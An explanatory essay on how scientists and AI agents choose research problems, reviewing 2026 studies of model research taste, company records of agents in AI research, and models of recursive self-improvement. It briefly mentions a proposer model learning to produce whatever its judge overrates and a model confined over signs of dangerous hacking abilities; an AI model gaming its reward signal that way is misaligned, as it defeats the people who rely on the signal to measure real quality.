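Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, gave the classic account of problem choice in his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), where he asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He described joining the chemists at lunch and asking them what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, after which they stopped welcoming him. In the autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the question all summer and found it worthwhile, though he had not changed his research.

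Hamming held that a problem is important if the scientist has a "reasonable attack" on it, not because its consequences are large. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would each have brought a Nobel Prize and a fortune, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew how to begin. He said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way into one of them. He also told a story, which he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had data that would have revealed nuclear fission. They were busy building more equipment and did not analyse the data, and others made the discovery in Europe.

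Hamming kept Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for broad questions such as how computers would change science. He noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done at first, but ten years later were working on slightly the wrong problems. People who left their doors open were interrupted more but picked up clues about what mattered.

Hamming's evidence is recollection and biography. He admitted that he could not prove that open office doors led to important work, and the biographies he read would not include scientists who thought about great questions every Friday and achieved nothing. His definition of an important problem, which requires a reasonable attack, holds up better than the habits he recommends. It also explains how faster coding changes which questions people ask, by giving some problems a reasonable attack they lacked before.

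### Finding out early that an attack will fail

A researcher often can't tell in advance whether her approach to a problem will work. In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt treats a project as a set of uncertain steps and recommends starting with those that reveal the most per hour of work about whether the project will fail.

Suppose two steps take t₁ and t₂ days and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the project ends if either fails. Starting with step 1 takes t₁ + p₁t₂ days on average, because she reaches step 2 only if step 1 succeeds. Starting with step 2 takes t₂ + p₂t₁. Step 1 should come first if

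(1 − p₁)/t₁ > (1 − p₂)/t₂,

that is, if it has the higher chance of failure per day of work. For example, the bird researcher may want to run her network inside a cheap camera in the woods, which takes three steps that she can do in any order.

| Step | Days | Chance of success | Chance of failure per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the camera's software | 10 | 95% | 0.5% |
| Shrink the network to fit the camera's chip | 5 | 50% | 10% |
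| Check that the pictures are sharp enough | 1 | 70% | 30% |

If she follows the order of the table, she works 15.2 days on average before she finishes or gives up, compared with 8.0 days in the reverse order. The chance that all three steps succeed is 33 per cent either way. If she moves on to a similar project after each one ends, she completes a project about every 46 days in the table's order and about every 24 days in the reverse order.

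An agent that wrote the camera's software instantly would cut the averages to 4.5 and 5.2 days, so a bad order would waste much less time. Faster coding doesn't help her decide whether anybody needs a camera that recognizes birds. She can estimate the chances of success and improve the estimates with small tests, but to choose between two projects she also has to know what each would be worth, which the tests don't measure.

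### Judging an idea before anybody has tried it

Laboratories, funders and reviewers usually judge ideas on paper. In a 2024 study, experts rated research ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by expert researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds, and reviewers scored the results. The model's ideas lost significantly more than the experts' on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in points:

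| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterward they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is selection. The model had written 4,000 candidate ideas for each topic, and a ranking program had picked the most promising. Like the best of many training runs, a winning idea probably owed part of its rating to luck, and that part would disappear once the idea was tested. An expert who writes down a single idea benefits less from luck, so the idea's rating should fall less. The ideas came from a system at least two years old, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of current models'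 ideas. But ratings given before an idea is tested can be misleading for newer models too.

Experienced researchers also disagree with each other about proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years in the field scored them, with four scoring each proposal. In the first scores, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68 per cent where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

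The benchmark is limited to 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, even 60 per cent is about two standard deviations above chance. Fable 5 agreed 48 per cent of the time when it reasoned briefly, so longer reasoning may help.

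Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better and each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 53 per cent agreement on the unfiltered pairs implies a q of about 0.62, so a judge who was always right would match a researcher's choice only about 62 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent agreement on the 92 clear pairs implies a q of about 0.87, while Fable 5's score on those pairs corresponds to finding the better proposal about 64 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, researchers do better than Fable 5 on the clear pairs, but one researcher's choice is a poor standard for testing a model on the unfiltered pairs.

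### What agents propose when nobody sets the question

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) relied less on paper judgments by attempting every experiment that the agents proposed. Six models each received seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, with the papers' code and a literature search but no suggested question. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, gave the probability of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Every model did this once alone and once as a team of copies, in which two drafted experiments, one criticized them and one made the final selection. A provider refused one of the 84 requests, leaving 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

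A separate agent, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran each experiment on one Nvidia A100 within 45 minutes. Of the 415 experiments, 412 produced a result. These two models and Grok 4.7 then audited the results. Kanke counted an experiment as sound if most auditors found it valid and faithful to its plan, as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 out of 3, and as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close earlier work. All three conditions were met by 194 of the 415 experiments. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper with an idea that the reviewing models thought few or none of ten researchers would have listed.

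| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5: alone | The same: as a team | Beyond the paper and non-obvious, out of about 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 |

The last column includes experiments that failed one of the other conditions. Two thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 per cent opened a new direction. One paper argued that its method was correct, and the four larger models, both alone and as teams, wrote the same check of that argument first.

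The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for a random pick. The experiment the agent wrote first did about as well, with the top-ranked one ahead by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first and then rank their ideas in the order they wrote them. Their top choices were also more likely to pass the threshold than their last choices (47 per cent against 29). An experiment that will probably come out as expected is a safe choice, but it often teaches less.

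An agent can avoid the choice by running all five experiments, at a cost of about $8 for each one that is sound, valuable and new. This is impractical when each experiment takes weeks on many chips, a case that Kanke did not test. The auditors were also language models, and two of the three had proposed experiments themselves. Like the agents, they ranked obvious experiments higher, so some of the agreement between them may come from preferences that language models share.

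Agents have a related weakness when people supply the question but no score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) had six agents work on the main questions of three recent conference papers whose findings the agents had not seen. Du and Chung worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to study whatever is easy to investigate, so they added a supervising agent that kept the others on a chosen direction, and regular pauses in which each agent reconsidered whether researchers would care about its work. The agents rediscovered 62.7 per cent of the papers' findings, against 15.4 per cent for a system of OpenAI's Codex agents. On one task, removing both additions lowered the share from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent.

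The agents did worst, at 41.9 per cent, on how a type of network remembers and forgets. They often tried to improve the network's memory performance, which they could measure, and rarely learned how it forgets. According to Du and Chung, the agents also spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting.

### Agreement with researchers as a measure

Because there is no score for good questions, many studies measure how closely a model's choices match those of people. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six models search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, then compared these with the papers researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026. They measured citation overlap as the number of sources two documents share divided by the number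 of distinct sources they cite between them, so two documents with 20 sources each and five in common score 5/35, or 14 per cent. To measure overlap in ideas, a language model compared the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, a shared approach counted almost four times as much as a shared motivation.

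The 2026 papers only partly resemble one another, so the human level was set at their similarity to each other. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. They still fell short of it with sets of proposals up to 17 times larger.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a community's directions more easily than its concrete approaches, but their own counts give some reason to doubt this. In automated research, the human papers covered 200 kinds of task, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that chose their own subjects covered 36. Agents covered 192 when a program assigned them topics and let them read each other's proposals, so the program accounted for much of the breadth.

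Matching people's choices is also an uncertain sign of quality. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. The proposals averaged 38.5 out of 100 overall and the papers 49.5, and reviewers gave the proposals a much lower chance of success. Reviewers also gave a lower chance of success to proposals with no counterpart among the papers than to those with one, 47 against 54, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But among the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and received the highest, 46.9. Each model had only 16 proposals in the review, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

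*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models would choose the next research step recommended in a paper. Its 80 questions, drawn from 19 machine learning papers, each gave a project's goal and results and two possible next steps, one recommended in the paper and one taken from a similar paper. Eight models answered every question twice, with the options in both orders. Each model picked the paper's recommended step both times on 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of questions, where random guessing would give 25 per cent, and the alternative both times on 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. On the remaining questions, the model's choice changed with the order.

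In a pilot, ten people gave 95 answers to 23 of the questions, each seeing the options in only one order, and 61 per cent of the answers matched the authors' choice. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, matched it in both orders on 67.5 per cent of questions and in one order on 17.5 per cent, or about 76 per cent of single answers. It may therefore predict authors better than other people do, though the questions were not the same. Always picking the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors 80 per cent of the time, so a high score does not require much judgment. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct. They report that where the authors had proposed an application or an improved method, the models often chose to test whether a method works at larger scale or in other settings.

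Agreement has a deeper flaw as a measure of taste, because a question is more valuable if nobody else is about to answer it. A model that proposed exactly the papers the community was about to write would score perfectly and add almost nothing. Hamming would have failed a test of agreement with the vice presidents at Bell Labs, who thought he had no sense of reality when he told them that computers would one day do nine out of ten experiments instead of one in ten.

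Citations measure what a community valued after seeing the results, which avoids part of this problem. But as Trehan and Chopra point out, they also reflect the researchers' fame, their laboratory's reputation, the journal's prestige and personal connections. They also take years to accumulate. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. The models did badly, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for taste.

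### Whether a model can learn it

Choosing a problem is an essential difficulty because it would remain even if tools wrote perfect code. It is harder to determine whether an AI system can learn to choose well.

A model may be able to learn which problems are worth working on. Hamming pointed out that Einstein and Shannon each did important work several times, which luck alone would not explain. Success also brings fame and better colleagues, so repeated success overstates the skill. But if they had a skill, they learned at least part of it from experience, and a model can read far more of the scientific record than any scientist. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train such a model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected the titles and abstracts of pairs of papers and marked which paper in each pair had more citations relative to comparable work. They trained one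 model, the Scientific Judge, to predict which paper that was, then used its predictions as the reward for training a second model, the Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

Because this method trains on citations, it has their faults. The Thinker may also learn to produce whatever the Judge overrates, as Lin and colleagues' proposer did with its forecaster. They could correct the forecaster with new experimental results during training, but anyone who trains on citations would have to wait years for comparable citation data.

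Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions about problems and sorted the causes of disagreement. About half of the disagreements concerned facts. In 23 per cent of cases, two researchers expected different results, for example on how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 17 per cent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know the earlier work. Reading, forecasting or a small experiment could settle these disagreements, and models are already improving at all three. In another 21 per cent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. These cases are the argument against models learning to choose problems, because no amount of data would show which researcher was right, although a laboratory could tell a model how it weighs these things.

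The parts of Hamming's definition therefore differ in what a model can learn about them. A model's judgment that an attack is reasonable is a forecast, which can prove right or wrong within days. To judge whether the answer would matter, a model needs current information about what people want and what other researchers are doing.

### The missing human baseline

None of these studies shows how well people choose problems. Kanke had no human participants, and Trehan and Chopra's pilot covered fewer than a third of their questions. The 77 per cent in TASTE measures agreement among researchers on clear cases, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. The human level in IdeaTaste comes from published papers, written by researchers who had already tried their ideas and could drop the ones that failed, while the agents wrote proposals without running anything.

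Kanke suggests giving agents and researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, with the chance to revise after the first results. The agents' side would be cheap, since proposing and running all 415 experiments cost roughly $1,600. If a researcher needed eight hours per paper, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for TasteVal's experts, having ten researchers each work on seven papers would cost about $67,000. The trial would still only compare choices among experiments that run for 45 minutes. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so a comparison over questions that take years to answer would end long after its models had been replaced.

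## What AI agents do in AI research and what people still do

A benchmark gives an agent a fixed task and budget, whereas researchers at the companies that build the models assign agents whatever work they need done. Records of that use therefore show which parts of the work people hand over and which they keep. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such records in 2026. Each company collected and interpreted its own figures, and most of the figures measure something narrower than the speed of research.

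### Running time and interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now had an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than people's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers more than $7,000.

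An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday, while one that fixes a bug in ten minutes adds almost nothing. The number of experiments per person running them also reached its highest level in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's supply of chips grew a lot over the same period, so nobody can tell from this figure how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

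OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August output had grown in every phase, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because plans are much shorter than the code that carries them out, so an agent could choose every experiment and still produce almost entirely code. OpenAI states more directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

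Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. An intervention might be a one-line answer or a change of plan, so the figure shows that long tasks need supervision but not how much.

Agents seem to have helped most with accidental difficulties. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

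Events in August suggest that a shortage of chips may limit these researchers once the code is easy. On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These numbers imply that Astra-class work had held about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. The researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if they were short of chips rather than code. However, the data cover only one week and one kind of training.

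### Anthropic's code and a 52-fold speed-up

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines by author and doesn't measure the time people spent specifying and reviewing the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

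Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already tuned the code for large training runs, where AlphaEvolve saved only 1 per cent. The results are still useful for comparing models, since they all started from the same code.

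Anthropic also tested judgment, using 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

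These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and there the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose a share w of all research decisions are bad ones. A model that wins 64 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest beats the researcher overall only if 64w + 20(1 − w) exceeds 50. Unless researchers choose badly more than 68 per cent of the time, then, following the model every time would make their choices worse. A researcher who asks for the model's suggestion only when she is stuck might still gain.

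In another project, agents tried to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the possible improvement in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

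### What it means for Claude to lead

In September Anthropic published a measure of AI involvement across its research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records such as Slack messages to rate the work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

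None of the work reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem, decide what needed doing and deploy the solution. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore rise to 100 per cent while people chose every problem. The share also doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished.

### From a fourfold gain to less than a twofold one

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's view of its research as a whole is much more modest. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its August risk report, the company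 described research as significantly faster with AI, but it did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The fourfold estimate may be too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines an earlier Anthropic risk report and points out that people rarely give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's survey of technical workers, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

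Even if the staff were right, research as a whole could go less than twice as fast. One reason is Brooks's bound. If agents did every coding task 52 times as fast and nothing else changed, research would go twice as fast only if coding had taken at least 51 per cent of the time. Another reason is that research also depends on chips. In the Cobb-Douglas production function from the debate over compute, with labour's share at one third as Ho and Whitfill estimate, four times the labour on the same chips makes research about 1.6 times (4^(1/3)) as fast. Doubling the pace would take eight times the labour.

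Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the work for that long, so the fixes did not bring the next model forward by four years.

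Meanwhile, work has piled up at other steps. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, so Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, and faster coding has lengthened the list that someone has to choose from.

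METR objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it. A model that cannot replace any scientist can still make all of them faster, so the finding that Opus 5 is no substitute for staff does not show how much it speeds up their work.

### Two unpublished papers

Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' internal work, but they can give agents real research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) objects to two common ways of testing agents' research ability. Narrow tasks with a checkable answer leave out open-ended research, and blind peer review of AI-written papers depends on overworked reviewers whose verdicts vary by chance. Kirgis and colleagues propose the shadow evaluation, which gives an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper. The answer cannot be in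 the agent's training data, and the people who wrote the paper grade what the agent produces.

In one test, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results.

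Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which did much worse on TasteVal than the newer Opus 5.5. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found the same pattern as in the companies' figures, with agents doing the engineering but lacking research judgment. Du and Chung's agents did better, rediscovering most of the findings of three papers, but they had a supervising agent. Reproducing some of a paper's findings is also easier than answering its question well enough to satisfy the people who wrote it.

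### Whether progress can sustain itself

If agents make research 1.6 times as fast, the next generation of models arrives sooner and may speed up research further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the conditions under which this loop would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

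r × c × x > 1.

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1, and a company has to double its effort each time its algorithms become twice as efficient to keep progressing at the same rate. The second number, c, is the gain in capability from better algorithms, measured on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. It is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points. The last number, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from each point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

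If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles it, which is just enough to keep the rate of progress from falling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for this to hold, switching models would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by 15 per cent.

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the gain over that span was fourfold, as in Anthropic's survey, each point contributed a factor of 4^(1/16), an increase of 9 per cent. They think the true figure is lower and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough. Anthropic says the gain in its research has not reached twofold. Using two instead of four lowers the estimate to about 4.4 per cent.

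But this is an average over more than a year in which the agents changed greatly, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight of the sixteen points, each of those eight brought a gain of 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. It rests on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list others. If research effort still triples each year and c stays at 6.5, the threshold moves like this:

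| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pre-training at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But research effort may have grown by much more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the sums involved, so it is a best guess that the loop falls short, and a change in one growth rate can reverse that result.

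Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that an acceleration would last, since AI helps with some algorithms more than others. If training splits its compute equally between two processes and agents improve only one, Brooks's bound applies to the compute, and overall efficiency can at most double. The researchers expect temporary growth spurts like this, and they think the largest will come where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster. The design of new architectures should gain less, because checking an idea requires a long training run.

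The acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents might get much better at tasks that improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a score, without getting better at most of the work that people pay for.

### Four expectations for automated research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss where the use of AI agents in AI research leads. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four expectations behind the participants' disagreements.

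In the first scenario, AI does an ever larger share of research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the remaining bottlenecks are soon removed, so productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. The second begins the same way, but growth fades because a given amount of compute and effort yields too little new science to sustain it. The third is Amdahl's law, the computer scientists' version of Brooks's bound. AI automates coding and running experiments but cannot devise whole research programmes, so that work limits the overall pace. The fourth is an expanding pie, in which progress may be very rapid but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

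Anthropic's trouble with code review fits the third expectation, and the company describes it in those terms. The fourth also has some support, since supervising dozens of agents is a job that hardly existed two years ago. But both developments also fit the early stage of the first, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will show in advance which expectation is right. People who expect an explosion can treat each bottleneck as a temporary lack of tools, while those who expect a plateau can reply that agents have automated the tasks that are easy to specify and check, so faster progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

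People disagree about whether AI agents can do more than engineering, and the two sides expect different results on some measurements. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research in four levels, which in ascending order are engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting directions and priorities. In mid-2025 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. TasteVal now tests much of the third, and models improved on it quickly, which counts against the idea that agents can only do engineering. There is still no comparable test for the top level, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation.

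The companies could provide some of the missing information without revealing their methods. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, which would show how much a company trusts its agents' judgment. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would bear directly on the dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson. Outsiders may also be able to check what the companies report. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'.
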